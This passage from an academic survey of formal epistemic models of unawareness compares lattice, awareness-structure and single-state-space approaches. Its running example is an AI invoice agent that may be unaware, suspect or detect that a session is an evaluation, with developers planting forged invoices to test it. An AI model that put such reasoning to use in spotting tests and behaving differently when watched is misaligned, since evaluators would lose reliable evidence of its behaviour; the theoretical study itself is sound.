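Suppose a user asks the invoice agent halfway through the session whether this is an evaluation. The simplest update adds the missing sentences to the list. The agent then knows explicitly what it knew only implicitly at w1, and it becomes the agent in doubt. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, argue that more than this can change.

Their agents can suspect that there is something they have not thought of. Shadow propositions represent this suspicion. They are placeholders for claims the agent believes exist but cannot spell out. A state the agent considers possible may contain one, several or none. When the agent becomes aware of a real claim, it replaces a shadow proposition with that claim and discards the states that had too few placeholders to make room for it.

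Suppose the agent has not yet checked the invoice, and suspects that the invoice is more likely to be bad if the agent has overlooked something. Let q be a shadow proposition.

| What the agent considers possible | Before the question | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing overlooked, invoice valid | 0.6 | discarded |
| Nothing overlooked, invoice not valid | 0.1 | discarded |
| Something overlooked, q false, invoice valid | 0.1 | 1/3 |
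| Something overlooked, q true, invoice not valid | 0.2 | 2/3 |

The agent learns from the question that it had overlooked something. It drops the first two possibilities and rescales the others to add up to 1, and t takes the truth value that q had. Its probability that the invoice is valid falls from 0.7 to 1/3, and its probability that this is a test is now 2/3. Yet nobody has told it that this is a test or given it any news about the invoice. If the user had said outright that the session is a test, Halpern and Piermont would treat this as two steps, in which the agent first becomes aware of t and then conditions on t in the ordinary way.

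This conflicts with reverse Bayesianism, a rule that Karni and Vierø proposed in 2013. Under that rule, becoming aware of something new does not change the relative likelihood an agent assigns to two old claims. In the invoice example, the odds of a valid invoice would stay at 7 to 3 rather than fall to 1 to 2. Halpern and Piermont reply that the existence of the new claim can itself be informative. In their example, someone who believes he fully understands a situation sees another person do something questionable and concludes that the person is irrational. He then becomes aware of a fact he had not considered, and finds it more likely that the person had a reason. The invoice agent might likewise think a colleague careless for approving a supplier whose address does not exist, until it becomes aware that there could be a test.

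Their argument seems right for agents that can reflect on their own limits, but the two rules can still agree in some cases. If the agent had thought the invoice equally likely to be valid whether or not it had overlooked something, discarding the first two possibilities would not have changed the odds. The result depends on whether the agent connects its blind spots with the claims it is already considering.

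An agent may also be unsure which of its vague suspicions the new claim corresponds to. If a state contains two shadow propositions, one true and one false, the agent can put t in the place of either, and Halpern and Piermont let it divide the probability between the two as it likes. They illustrate this with restaurants deciding whether to display a hygiene rating. A meal is worth 1, 2 or 3 to a customer, depending on the restaurant's quality, and the customer initially gives these levels probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, for an expected value of 7/4. A customer who has never heard of ratings concludes nothing from an empty window, and so still expects 7/4. If the middle restaurant displays its rating and the customer interprets it correctly, the customer expects 2. But if the customer takes it for the lower grade of a two-grade scheme, the customer expects only 4/3, and the restaurant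 would have done better to display nothing. Developers who mention an evaluation to the invoice agent face the same uncertainty, since the agent may suppose that somebody is evaluating the supplier.

If the agent was certain that it had overlooked nothing, the question is an event to which it gave probability zero, and Halpern and Piermont's rule places no constraint on what it believes next. Ordinary conditioning has the same limit. The model therefore makes no prediction about what such an agent believes after it hears about tests.

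In this model, the states that the unaware agent considers possible do not contain t, though they may contain a placeholder for it. The true state contains t, so it is not one of them. Halpern and Piermont have thus given the agent both its own list and its own states. A model can also do without the list, although Schipper quotes Thijsse, who wrote in 1991 that he believed a purely semantic approach was impossible because awareness is psychological in nature.

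### A lattice of state spaces

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper's *Interactive Unawareness* (2004) replaces the single state space with several, ordered by how much they can describe. The spaces form a lattice, which means that for any collection of them, there is a least rich space that is at least as rich as all of them, and a richest space that is no richer than any of them. The claims p and t require four spaces.

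| Space | States |
|---|---|
| p and t | w1, w2, w3, w4, as before |
| p only | x1 (the invoice is valid), x2 (it is not) |
| t only | y1 (the session is a test), y2 (it is live work) |
| neither | z, which describes nothing |

A projection maps each state to a poorer space by deleting whatever that space cannot express. Deleting the information about tests turns w1 and w2 into x1, and w3 and w4 into x2. Deleting the information about the invoice turns w1 and w3 into y1, and w2 and w4 into y2. Every state projects to z.

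An event consists of a set of states B within one space, called its base, and every state in a richer space that projects into B. The event is written B↑. So p is {x1}↑, which is {x1, w1, w2}, and t is {y1}↑, which is {y1, w1, w3}. The negation of B↑ is the event whose base is the complement of B within B's own space, so "not t" is {y2, w2, w4}. The states x1, x2 and z belong neither to t nor to its negation, because the claim can't be expressed in their spaces, and so the model drops the real-states assumption.

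Contradictions need special treatment. "The invoice is valid and not valid" and "the session is a test and not a test" are both true nowhere, but Heifetz and colleagues count them as different events because they belong to different spaces. Call them ∅p and ∅t. Their negations are the corresponding tautologies, "p or not p" and "t or not t", which also differ:

- "p or not p" is {x1, x2, w1, w2, w3, w4}
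- "t or not t" is {y1, y2, w1, w2, w3, w4}

The nine states have 512 subsets, of which only a few are events. Counting one contradiction for each space, there are 26.

The possibility correspondence, now written Π, assigns to each state a set of states that all lie in a single space, which may be poorer than the space of the original state. For the invoice agent, that is the space that mentions only p:

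- Π(w1) = Π(w2) = Π(x1) = {x1}
- Π(w3) = Π(w4) = Π(x2) = {x2}
- Π(y1) = Π(y2) = Π(z) = {z}

Heifetz and colleagues impose further conditions, all of which hold here. The true state must be in Π(w)↑, so that the agent's possibilities include an accurate, though perhaps less detailed, description of the true state. The agent must have the same possibilities in every state it considers possible, which gives it introspection. Projecting a state to a poorer space must not give the agent new knowledge or awareness, or remove any that the poorer space can still express.

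As usual, K(E) is the set of states w where Π(w) lies inside E, meaning the states where the agent knows E. If there are no such states, K(E) is the contradiction that belongs to E's space. Heifetz and colleagues adopt Modica and Rustichini's definition of unawareness, U(E) = ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)).

| | E = p | E = t |
|---|---|---|
| E | {x1, w1, w2} | {y1, w1, w3} |
| K(E) | {x1, w1, w2} | ∅t |
| ¬K(E) | {x2, w3, w4} | {y1, y2, w1, w2, w3, w4} |
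| K(¬K(E)) | {x2, w3, w4} | ∅t |
| U(E) | ∅p | {y1, y2, w1, w2, w3, w4} |

At w1 the agent knows p, is aware of p and is unaware of t. No standard model allows this non-trivial unawareness. We can also read the agent's awareness from the correspondence because, as Schipper notes, an agent is aware of an event exactly when the states it considers possible can express that event. Here, x1 can express p but not t.

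The model also avoids the unwanted beliefs about tests. At w1 the agent knows exactly the three events that contain x1: p, "p or not p", and the set of all nine states. The agent does not know "p or t". Expressing "p or t" takes the vocabulary of both claims, so its base is in the richest space and the event is {w1, w2, w3}, which does not contain x1.

### Where the 1998 proof stops

Heifetz and colleagues show that plausibility, KU introspection and AU introspection all hold in their model, as do necessitation and monotonicity. In a standard model, this combination would make the agent aware of everything. Two of the three steps of the proof by Dekel and colleagues still go through:

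1. U(t) ⊆ U(U(t)), by AU introspection.
2. U(U(t)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(t))), by plausibility.

The third step replaced ¬K(U(t)) with the set of all states, because the agent never knows that it is unaware of t. It still never knows this, but K(U(t)) is now ∅t. The negation of ∅t is "t or not t", which is smaller than the set of all states. By necessitation the agent knows the set of all states, but it does not know "t or not t". Heifetz and colleagues prove that an agent knows the tautology belonging to an event's space exactly when it is aware of the event. This is their version of weak necessitation, the condition behind Dekel and colleagues' second theorem. Under this version, an agent that is aware of p knows the tautology about p but need not know the one about t.

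The result depends on the restricted events and the new negation. Suppose we put the nine states into one ordinary state space, keep Π, and let every subset count as an event. Then w1 is not in Π(w1), so at w1 the agent considers only false states possible, and the theorem of Dekel and colleagues applies again. So if we give the agent poorer states to think about, we must also change what counts as a claim.

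This makes the difference between giving up real states and giving up event sufficiency less sharp than it seems. The tautologies "p or not p" and "t or not t" are still true in exactly the same complete states, of which there are four, but the agent knows only one of the tautologies. Event sufficiency holds in the lattice only if we count the incomplete states too. Holliday suggests treating the lattice's "events" as pairs of a set of complete states and a subject matter. On this reading, the two tautologies have the same truth conditions but different subject matters.

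The finer events no longer obey classical logic. Holliday points out that the usual equivalence between "E and (E or F)" and E fails in the lattice. With our claims, "p and (p or t)" is {w1, w2}, whereas p is {x1, w1, w2}. Contraposition fails too. "The invoice is valid and this is a test" implies "the invoice is valid", but "the invoice is not valid" does not imply "it is not the case that the invoice is valid and this is a test", because the first negation is true at x2 and the second cannot be expressed there. Someone who thinks of implication as a relation between truth conditions will find this a serious drawback, but it is more reasonable if implication is supposed to tell us which conclusions an agent could draw with the words it has.

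### Several agents, and states that describe minds

The nine states are enough only because the agent is unaware of tests whatever happens. Suppose instead that the error planted in w3 is so crude that the agent realises it is being tested, so that Π(w3) is {w3}. Projecting w3 to the space that mentions only t gives y1, and because projections preserve knowledge, the agent must know at y1 that this is a test. But w1 also projects to y1. At w1 the agent is supposed to be unaware of tests, and a projection may not give it knowledge that it lacked. So no correspondence on these nine states can describe an agent that is aware of the test at w3 and unaware of it at w1. The states have to specify what the agent knows and is aware of, as well as describe the session. Heifetz and colleagues use states of this kind in an example with two claims and one agent, where the richest space has 36 states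 and the whole lattice has 49.

They accept the extra machinery because they are mainly interested in situations with several agents. Suppose the developers know whether the session is a test but not whether this invoice is valid. At w1 they consider w1 and w3 possible. The invoice agent is unaware of t in both states, so the developers know that it is unaware of t. The agent considers only x1 possible, and at x1 the developers consider x1 and x2 possible. The agent therefore knows that they do not know whether the invoice is valid, but it does not occur to the agent that they might know something about a test. In these models an agent can't attribute to anyone else an idea that it lacks itself.

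Modica and Rustichini's 1999 model could not describe this situation. It has one space of complete states and a poorer space for each vocabulary the agent might have, and the agent considers possible only states in the space for its own vocabulary. Schipper regards it as the single-agent case of the lattice. If we add a second agent, the first must regard the second as aware of everything the first is aware of, because the model does not connect a poorer space to one that is poorer still. Developers who think about tests therefore could not regard the invoice agent as unaware of them.

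Heifetz and colleagues show that their interactive model changes what we predict. A firm is worth 100. Its owner is aware of a possible lawsuit that would reduce the value by 10, while a buyer is aware of a possible innovation that would add 10, and each is unaware of the other's possibility. At a price of 100, both strictly prefer to trade. Each also expects the other to be willing, since neither thinks the other has any reason to value the firm at more or less than 100. Their willingness to trade is common knowledge. In a standard model where what agents know is true and they know what they know, two agents cannot have common knowledge that both are willing to trade while each expects to gain from the other's loss.

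### How far the models agree

Jing Li's 2009 product model, which Schipper describes, makes subject matter explicit. It starts with a set of yes-or-no questions, here "Is the invoice valid?" and "Is this session a test?". A complete state answers all of them. An event is a set of complete states together with the questions it is about, and an agent is unaware of the event if it doesn't have all of those questions in mind. The tautologies "the session is a test or it is not" and "the invoice is valid or it is not" contain the same complete states but are about different questions. The invoice agent has only the invoice question in mind, so it is aware of only the second tautology.

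In Modica and Rustichini's 1999 model, an agent that knows a sentence also knows any provably equivalent sentence that contains the same basic claims. This logical rule is, in effect, event sufficiency restricted to sentences with the same subject matter.

Schipper collects several theorems that closely relate these models to the list of sentences. Halpern and Rêgo proved in 2008 that the lattice is equivalent to Fagin and Halpern's model, provided that the latter's possibility sets form a partition and its awareness sets obey the two restrictions described above. For every model of one kind, there is a model of the other in which the same sentences about knowledge and awareness are true. To turn a list into a lattice, they copy each state once for each vocabulary. The invoice agent's list model has four states and four possible vocabularies, so this gives 16 states. Our lattice has only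 nine because their method does not merge copies that have become indistinguishable. Halpern had proved a similar single-agent result in 2001 for Modica and Rustichini's 1999 model, and Heinsalu proved one in 2012 for Li's single-agent model.

We therefore can't use what the invoice agent explicitly knows or is aware of to show that one of these models is right and another wrong. The choice depends on what we want to do with them. A list can also describe agents that reason badly, if we lift the restrictions. The lattice contains the agent's own view of its situation, as the two spaces that do not mention t. An awareness structure doesn't contain that view, and Schipper points out that an unaware agent who was shown the structure would presumably become aware of what it had been missing.

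### One space of partial possibilities

Holliday's 2024 model also uses incomplete states but keeps classical logic. It puts all the states in a single space and orders them by refinement. For the invoice agent, we can use z, x1, x2 and w1 to w4, leaving out y1 and y2. Here x1 and x2 refine z, w1 and w2 refine x1, and w3 and w4 refine x2. An incomplete possibility belongs to the negation of an event if none of its refinements belongs to the event. It belongs to "E or F" if, however we refine it, we can go on refining it until we reach E or F. This gives sixteen events, corresponding exactly to those of the original four-state model. "p or not p" and "t or not t" are again the same event, the set of all possibilities, and the agent knows it.

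Unawareness comes from a separate correspondence, which lists the possibilities the agent can entertain. An agent is aware of an event if, for every possibility it can entertain, it can also entertain the least specific refinements of that possibility in which the event holds and the least specific ones in which it fails. Suppose that at w1 the invoice agent can entertain only z, x1 and x2. The least specific refinements of z in which the invoice is valid or not valid are x1 and x2, so the agent is aware of p. The least specific refinements in which the session is a test are w1 and w3, which the agent can't entertain, so it is unaware of t. It is also unaware of "p or t", because w3 is one of the least specific refinements in which that holds. Holliday requires awareness for explicit knowledge, so the agent explicitly knows p but not "p or t".

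This model can represent the agent that notices the crude error in w3 if we let the agent entertain all seven possibilities at w3 and only z, x1 and x2 elsewhere. At w1 it is then unaware of t and unaware of being unaware of it, as AU introspection requires. But if we make the agent unaware of tests in every possibility, the event that it is unaware of them is the set of all possibilities. The agent knows that event, so KU introspection fails. Holliday would presumably reply that the agent can know this event without having any thought about tests. Anyone who wants to attribute specific thoughts to the agent will prefer a list or a lattice, in which knowing the event and having a thought about tests can be represented separately.

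Holliday keeps awareness separate from knowledge mainly because of an example in which a fraudulent firm deceives an investor. In the full model of this example, the investor is unaware that such a sophisticated fraud is possible, but he is aware of the possibility of profit because he believes in it. The same reasoning applies to a tested agent. Suppose the developers have forged an invoice so well that the agent believes it is valid, and believes that it knows this, but has no idea that anyone might plant an invoice. Holliday's model can describe the agent as aware of the claim that the invoice is valid, wrong about that claim, and unaware of the test. Under the definition that Heifetz and colleagues use, the agent would have to be unaware of the claim that the invoice is valid.

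The lattice itself does not cause this. If we determine what an agent is aware of from the space that contains its possibilities, as Schipper also does, we can drop the requirement that these possibilities be accurate. An agent that takes every invoice to be valid would consider only x1 possible, even at w3. It would then be aware of p, wrong about p and unaware of t. A second correspondence could represent its knowledge. But Board, Chung and Schipper found in 2011 that KU introspection can fail without the lattice's requirements of accuracy and introspection, so extending the lattice to false belief means losing some of the properties that made it attractive.

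Holliday also distinguishes two ways of being overconfident. In one, the agent's information is consistent with a planted invoice, but the agent never considers that possibility because it can't entertain it. In the other, the agent can entertain the possibility but wrongly believes it has ruled it out. He says an agent has information-based beliefs if it never makes the second kind of mistake. He suggests that experiments could investigate how far people's false beliefs go together with unawareness, but he doesn't propose a procedure. For the invoice agent, the obvious procedure would be to mention tests and see whether its confidence in the invoice falls. The result would be hard to interpret because, as Halpern and Piermont's update shows, the agent's confidence might fall for either of two reasons: it can now entertain a possibility that its information had never excluded, or it has learned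 from the mention of tests that it overlooks things.

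## Keeping one state space by limiting the axioms

Fritz and Lederman think a single space of ordinary states can represent unawareness, so the 1998 theorem does not force us to adopt a list or a lattice. They accept the proof, but point out that it needs plausibility, KU introspection and AU introspection to hold in every state of the model. Dekel and colleagues' reasons for these conditions concern an agent in a situation we want to describe, and most models also contain states that describe no such situation.

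### States that a model is not about

Suppose an analyst wants to predict what someone will do after a coin they can't see has landed heads. The model needs a state in which the coin landed tails, since otherwise the person would know that it landed heads. But the analyst isn't interested in what the person does in that state. Fritz and Lederman call a state "real" if it represents a situation the model is meant to describe, and "subjective" if it helps to specify what the agent knows or is aware of at a real state. A state may be both. We will call their real states "target states", because "real states" is already the name of an assumption about truth and falsity.

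Economists often impose a condition on the target states alone. To model rational players who do not believe each other to be rational, they include states in which the players are irrational, but still predict that the players are rational. Fritz and Lederman ask why unawareness should be different. The case for KU introspection gives good reason to impose it at w1, where the invoice agent has no idea of a test, but not at a state that is in the model only because the agent cannot rule it out.

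They also argue that some of these states must violate KU introspection. The first two steps of the 1998 proof need the conditions to hold only at w1. These steps show that if the agent is unaware of the test there, it does not know that it does not know that it is unaware. In these models, an agent fails to know a claim only if it considers possible a state where the claim is false. So at w1 it must consider possible a state in which it *does* know that it is unaware of the test. The theorem's assumptions rule out such states, which leads to the contradiction.

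To show that the three conditions can hold at a target state, Fritz and Lederman give a three-state example that turns out to have Watson's correspondence, with P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b} and P(c) = {a, b, c}. They change only what Watson is aware of:

U({a}) = U({a, c}) = {a, c}, and U(E) = ∅ for every other event E

The target state is c, where nobody broke in. At c, Watson is unaware of {a}, the event that there was a human intruder. He is also unaware of being unaware of it, since U({a}) is {a, c} and he is unaware of {a, c}. He does not know that he is unaware of it, because he considers b possible. All three conditions hold at c. At a, however, he knows there was a human intruder, is unaware of it, and knows that he is unaware of it, which violates plausibility and KU introspection. The proof fails at its third step, which requires K(U({a})) to be empty, because here it is {a}.

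Fritz and Lederman prove a general result that covers this example. It applies to any knowledge operator under which the agent does not know a contradiction at the target state. We can make the agent unaware of an event E at that state, with all three conditions holding, if and only if the agent neither knows E nor knows that it does not know E, and the same goes for some event that is true at that state. Watson meets both requirements at c.

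### Is it legitimate to limit the axioms?

Epistemic models usually impose their axioms at every state. This ensures that the agent knows the axioms hold, knows that it knows this, and so on, because by necessitation it knows whatever holds at every state. If we impose the axioms at only some states, the agent may not know that they apply to it. This seems harmless for an agent with no idea of a test, which should not know general truths about its own awareness of tests. Fritz and Lederman show that we can restore the missing knowledge for claims the agent is aware of. Their example still works if we require the agent to know that the three conditions hold for each such claim, to know that it knows this, and so on.

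They add that the literature on unawareness gave up the practice long ago. The sentence "the session is a test or it is not" is not true in some states of the alternative that Dekel and colleagues sketched, or in some states of the lattice of Heifetz and colleagues. If a law of logic may fail in a subjective state, there seems to be no reason why KU introspection may not fail there too.

The comparison is a fair reply to the theorem, but lattice states are easier to understand. A lattice state that leaves out tests describes the session as the agent could describe it. A state in which the agent knows that it is unaware of the test could not occur, if being unaware means being unable to entertain the claim. The irrational players are not a precedent, because people can be irrational. Fritz and Lederman reply that such states need no interpretation of their own, and that we should understand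 them only through what they imply about the agent at the target states. On that view, we can no longer think of a state as a possibility the agent has in mind. The title of the 1998 paper is still too strong, since a standard model can contain the unawareness it was supposed to preclude.

### Attending, conceiving and processing

How far this helps depends on what "aware" means. Fritz and Lederman distinguish attending to something, having the concepts needed to conceive of it, and being able to process it. The first two match senses that Elliott found in Fagin and Halpern's work. Before Sherlock Holmes pointed out that the dog did nothing in the night, Inspector Gregory was not attending to that fact, though he could easily conceive of it. He might be unable to process a very long tautology about the dog, even though he has every concept in it. The invoice agent would fail in the same way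 if it had the concept of a test but could not work out that a tangled log entry means that the session is a test.

Fritz and Lederman concede that a single state space may not capture processing. Part of processing a sentence is finding out what it means, so the objects of processing are sentences, and an agent may be able to process one sentence but not another that is true in exactly the same states. By contrast, they take attending and conceiving to be relations to what sentences express, which they identify with sets of states. Without that identification, another of their arguments, about awareness of conjunctions, would also raise problems for standard models of attending and conceiving.

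### Partitions of the state space

For attending and conceiving, they propose a model with two parts. The first part is a possibility correspondence, which gives the agent's knowledge. The states the agent considers possible must always include the true one, and the agent must know that it knows whatever it knows. The second part assigns to each state a partition of the whole state space into cells. The agent is aware of an event at a state if the event is a union of cells of that state's partition.

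If awareness is attention, the partition represents a question. Each cell is a complete answer, each union of cells is a partial answer, and an agent attends to the question when it attends to all its partial answers. If awareness is the ability to conceive, an agent that has negation and conjunction can also conceive of the negation of anything it can conceive of, and of any conjunction of such things. The events it can conceive of are therefore exactly the unions of cells of some partition.

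The invoice agent's model can keep the original four states, with {w1, w2} and {w3, w4} as the cells in every state. These cells separate p from not-p but not t from not-t. The agent is aware of four events: p, not-p, the empty event and the whole space. It is unaware of t, because t contains w1 but not w2, and of "p or t", because that event contains w3 but not w4.

Fritz and Lederman define explicit belief with probabilities. They start with an ordinary probability measure μ, keep its values for the events the agent is aware of, and leave it undefined for the rest. The agent explicitly believes an event if the restricted measure gives it probability 1. Suppose the agent has checked the invoice, and μ gives w1 and w2 probability 1/2 each. Then p and "p or t" both have probability 1 under μ, and t has probability 1/2. After the restriction, p still has probability 1, but the probabilities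 of "p or t" and t are undefined. The agent explicitly believes that the invoice is valid and has no opinion about tests. An agent in doubt could have the same μ with a finer partition, and would then give t probability 1/2.

So far the model describes the tested agent well, but it violates all three of the 1998 conditions in every state. The agent is unaware of t everywhere, so the event that it is unaware of t is the whole space, which it knows and is aware of. To satisfy the conditions at w1, we have to let the agent's awareness vary, so we add a state w5 in which the invoice is valid and the agent has noticed that it is in a test.

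| State | Invoice | Session | States considered possible | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (target) | valid | test | w1, w2, w5 | {w1, w2, w5}, {w3, w4} |
| w2 | valid | live | w2 | {w1, w2, w5}, {w3, w4} |
| w3 | not valid | test | w3, w4 | {w1, w2, w5}, {w3, w4} |
| w4 | not valid | live | w3, w4 | {w1, w2, w5}, {w3, w4} |
| w5 | valid | test | w5 | each state by itself |

Now p is {w1, w2, w5} and t is {w1, w3, w5}. At w1 the agent knows p, is aware of p and is unaware of t. It is aware of t only at w5, so U(t) is {w1, w2, w3, w4}. For t, the three conditions hold or fail as follows.

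| Condition | Holds at | Fails at |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | w1, w5 | w2, w3, w4 |
| KU introspection | w1, w5 | w2, w3, w4 |
| AU introspection | every state | none |

The important failure is of KU introspection at w2, where the agent considers only w2 possible and so knows that it is unaware of t. At w1 the agent cannot rule out w2, so w2 fills the role that the argument about subjective states required. If we also wanted to predict what an unaware agent does in live work, we would need a state other than w2 as the target.

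### The trouble with plausibility

All three conditions are supposed to hold at w1 for every claim. They hold for t, but plausibility fails for "p or t". The agent knows "p or t" because it knows p, yet it is unaware of "p or t". Changing the correspondence would not help, because plausibility implies that an agent is aware of whatever it knows. Any agent that knows p would therefore have to be aware of "p or t". It is also aware of not-p and can combine the two, so it would be aware of "the invoice is not valid and this is a test". Its partition would then have to separate w3 from w4, and the agent would have an idea of a test, though only for faulty invoices.

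The examples in which Fritz and Lederman satisfy all three conditions support this. In their main example of a partition model, the agent at the target state knows only what is true in every state, so it has no substantial knowledge to cause the problem. In another example, two traders, Alice and Bob, both start by assigning equal probability to five states. One act pays 1, 5, 7, 5 and 1 in the five states, and the other always pays 4. Bob learns nothing and expects 3.8 from the first act, so he prefers the second. Alice prefers the first act in every state. At state 1, for instance, she has narrowed the possibilities to the first three states and expects 13/3. The example shows that a standard model with unawareness can allow speculative trade. But at state 1 Alice's partition puts each of the two states she has ruled out in its own cell, and groups only states 2 and 3, which she still considers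 possible.

So their results refute the claim that the three conditions force an agent to be aware of everything, but they do not provide an agent that knows the invoice is valid, is unaware of a test whatever the invoice is like, and satisfies plausibility for every claim. Fritz and Lederman would probably not mind, because they doubt plausibility. People can know something without attending to it. Most readers, for example, knew that the universe contains more than four stars, but few were thinking about the number of stars before they read this sentence. If we drop plausibility for stored knowledge and take the agent's outlook from its explicit beliefs, "p or t" is no longer a problem.

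The five-state model also contains a case of the kind that led Holliday to weaken plausibility. The event {w1} is that the invoice is valid and the agent is in a test it has not noticed. The agent never knows this event, because at w1 it cannot rule out w2, and in the other states the event is false. "The agent does not know {w1}" is therefore true in every state. At the target state itself, the agent knows this while being unaware of {w1}, so we cannot dismiss the case by appealing to subjective states.

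### What can be proved about these models

Fritz and Lederman give a short list of axioms and rules for the logic of partition models, and prove that a formula is derivable from them exactly when it is true in every state of every partition model. The axioms for knowledge are those of the modal logic S4. The axioms for awareness make an agent aware of the tautology, of the negation of anything it is aware of, and of the conjunction of any two things it is aware of. If two sentences are provably equivalent, a further rule makes the agent aware of both or neither. Any formula that is not derivable is false in some state of a finite model, so the logic is decidable, meaning a mechanical procedure can determine whether any given formula is derivable.

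These results cover partition models in general, whether or not they satisfy the 1998 conditions. For models that satisfy the conditions at a target state, Fritz and Lederman only conjecture an axiomatisation. The conjectured axiomatisation adds plausibility and AU introspection to the theorems of the basic logic. It leaves out the rule that the agent knows every theorem, because an agent at the target state need not know that the added axioms hold.

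A standard state space also makes it easy to add quantifiers over claims. In the main example of a partition model, the agent at the target state knows that it is unaware of something, but there is no particular thing that it knows it is unaware of. Some earlier models by Halpern could not represent such an agent.

### Revising necessitation

Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, also keeps a single state space, but changes the knowledge operator instead of limiting the axioms. The new operator removes from K(E) the states in which the agent is unaware of E:

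K′(E) = K(E) \ U(E)

This changes nothing for any event smaller than the whole space Ω. For Ω itself, Rathke lets U(Ω) contain every state in which the agent is unaware of something, so K′(Ω) = Ω \ U(Ω). He calls this "R necessitation". The last step of the 1998 proof relied on the agent knowing Ω in every state. Under the revised operator, the agent does not know Ω in exactly the states in U(Ω), so the contradiction disappears.

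Rathke argues that we have to make this change because unawareness is incompatible with necessitation, on the grounds that negative introspection implies necessitation and unawareness violates negative introspection. But necessitation can still hold when negative introspection fails. In the original Watson model, negative introspection fails at c, and Watson still knows Ω there.

The revised operator, applied to Watson, gives the same knowledge as Tada's example, in which the agent at c knows nothing. If we define unawareness as Rathke does, as ignorance at every level, then the tested agent in the five-state model above is unaware of t at w1 but still knows p. However, it no longer knows Ω, so it knows that the invoice is valid without knowing that the invoice is valid or not valid. Monotonicity and weak necessitation both fail.

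A later version, Rathke (2024), in *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness*, starts from the assumption that an agent unaware of something at a state considers no states possible there, so P(w) is empty. On the usual definition such an agent would know everything, even contradictions, because the empty set lies inside every event. Rathke therefore requires P(w) to be non-empty for knowledge:

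K′(E) = {w : ∅ ≠ P(w) ⊆ E}

U′(Ω) is now the set of states where P(w) is empty, and the old derivation becomes

U′(Ω) ⊆ U′(U′(Ω)) ⊆ ¬K′(¬K′(U′(Ω))) = ¬K′(Ω) = U′(Ω)

In the original, the last term was the empty set. The new chain is consistent, but an agent with an empty P(w) knows no event. If the invoice agent is unaware of the test in this way at w1, it neither knows that the invoice is valid nor is aware of that claim. The revised operator satisfies monotonicity, so the 1998 theorem already allowed this outcome.

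Rathke also recognises a wider kind of unawareness, which the agent might overcome by introspection. His example has four states, with P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b}, P(c) = ∅ and P(d) = {a, b, c, d}. At d, the agent can be unaware of {a} even though its set of possibilities is not empty. But the only event it knows at d is Ω, and Rathke accepts that this wider unawareness violates AU introspection, which was the original objection to Watson.

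## A possible-worlds model in which the unaware agent still has beliefs

Fritz and Lederman derive an agent's explicit beliefs by starting with what its information supports and removing the events it is unaware of. Elliott also keeps a single space of complete states, which he calls possible worlds, but he specifies the agent's beliefs directly. He argues that an agent in such a space can be unaware of some claims and still satisfy plausibility and AU introspection, as long as the model describes what the agent believes and not what it knows. He has a good reason for treating belief differently from knowledge. The small model he uses to complete the argument doesn't work, but another one does. His paper dates from 2018 and seems never to have appeared in a journal, since his curriculum vitae (Elliott 2026) lists it under neither publications nor work in progress.

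### Separate lists for belief and awareness

In Elliott's model, each world has a list of the events the agent believes and a list of the events it is aware of. These lists contain events rather than sentences, which are what Fagin and Halpern's awareness sets contain, so two claims that are true in the same worlds are either both on a list or both missing from it. The model therefore keeps both event sufficiency and real states. We write B(E) for the set of worlds where the agent believes E and, as before, U(E) for the set where it is unaware of E.

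In each of the four original states of the invoice example, let the agent's awareness list contain p, "not p", the empty event ∅ and the whole space Ω. At w1, let its belief list contain p and Ω, so that the agent believes the invoice is valid and has no opinion about tests. It doesn't believe "p or t", because that event, {w1, w2, w3}, is not on its belief list. No possibility correspondence can make the agent believe p without believing "p or t", because any set P(w1) that lies inside p also lies inside "p or t".

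Dekel and colleagues report that a knowledge operator comes from a possibility correspondence exactly when it satisfies necessitation and monotonicity, and the agent knows two events separately just when it knows their conjunction. Elliott doesn't require his belief lists to satisfy monotonicity or the rule about conjunctions. He uses a more flexible structure, which goes back to work by Richard Montague and Dana Scott in 1970. It allows an agent to believe that the invoice is valid and that the supplier is new without believing the conjunction. Elliott wants this flexibility because real agents do fail to combine their beliefs, and he thinks a model should be able to describe that failure separately from unawareness.

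### Four conditions on the lists

The lists cannot be completely arbitrary if they are to represent what an agent believes and what it can entertain. Elliott imposes four conditions at every world:

- If the agent believes an event, it is aware of that event.
- If it is aware of an event, it is aware of the event's negation.
- If it is aware of two events, it is aware of their conjunction.
- If it is aware of Ω, it believes Ω.

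Elliott considers it true by definition that belief involves awareness, given that awareness is the ability to entertain a claim. For negation, he argues that having a concept involves being able to tell what falls under it from what doesn't. He adds that the way an agent represents the world may already enable it to represent negations. For example, a treasure map shows where the treasure is not by leaving those places without an X, although it has no symbol for "not".

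His case for conjunction is similar. A map that puts Sydney northeast of Melbourne and northeast of Canberra represents both facts without a symbol for "and". An agent may keep two beliefs separate and never combine them, but it still has everything it needs to represent the combination.

The conditions on negation and conjunction together imply that an agent aware of any proposition is also aware of Ω. If it is aware of p, it is aware of "not p", and so of "p and not p", which is ∅. It is then also aware of the negation of ∅, which is Ω. By the last condition on the list, the agent believes Ω, the tautology. Elliott includes this condition mostly for simplicity, and shows how to do without it. It resembles weak necessitation, which Dekel and colleagues added for their second theorem.

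The model does not require an agent that is aware of a conjunction to be aware of both conjuncts. For example, p is the same event as "(p or t) and (p or not t)", and the invoice agent is aware of p but of neither conjunct. If we required awareness of the conjuncts, every agent that was aware of anything would be aware of everything. An agent aware of p would be aware of "p and not p", which is the same event as "t and not t" in a model where contents are sets of worlds, so the agent would have to be aware of t. Elliott takes this argument from Fritz and Lederman. He thinks the requirement appeals to us only because we imagine that the objects of belief have parts, as sentences do.

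Elliott also rejects the usual rule that an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of every basic claim in it. We used that rule to write the invoice agent's list of sentences, so the agent could think about its own knowledge and awareness as soon as it could think about invoices. Elliott objects that having beliefs does not require having the concept of belief. An animal or an alien might believe many things without being able to think that it, or anyone else, believes anything. Similarly, an invoice agent might have no way of representing itself. In his models, an agent can be aware of p without being aware of the event that it believes p.

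### Narrow implicit belief

Elliott's distinction between the broad and narrow senses of implicit belief now has a precise form. In the broad sense, the agent implicitly believes an event at a world if the event contains every world that belongs to all the events the agent believes there. In the narrow sense, the agent implicitly believes such an event only if it is also aware of the event.

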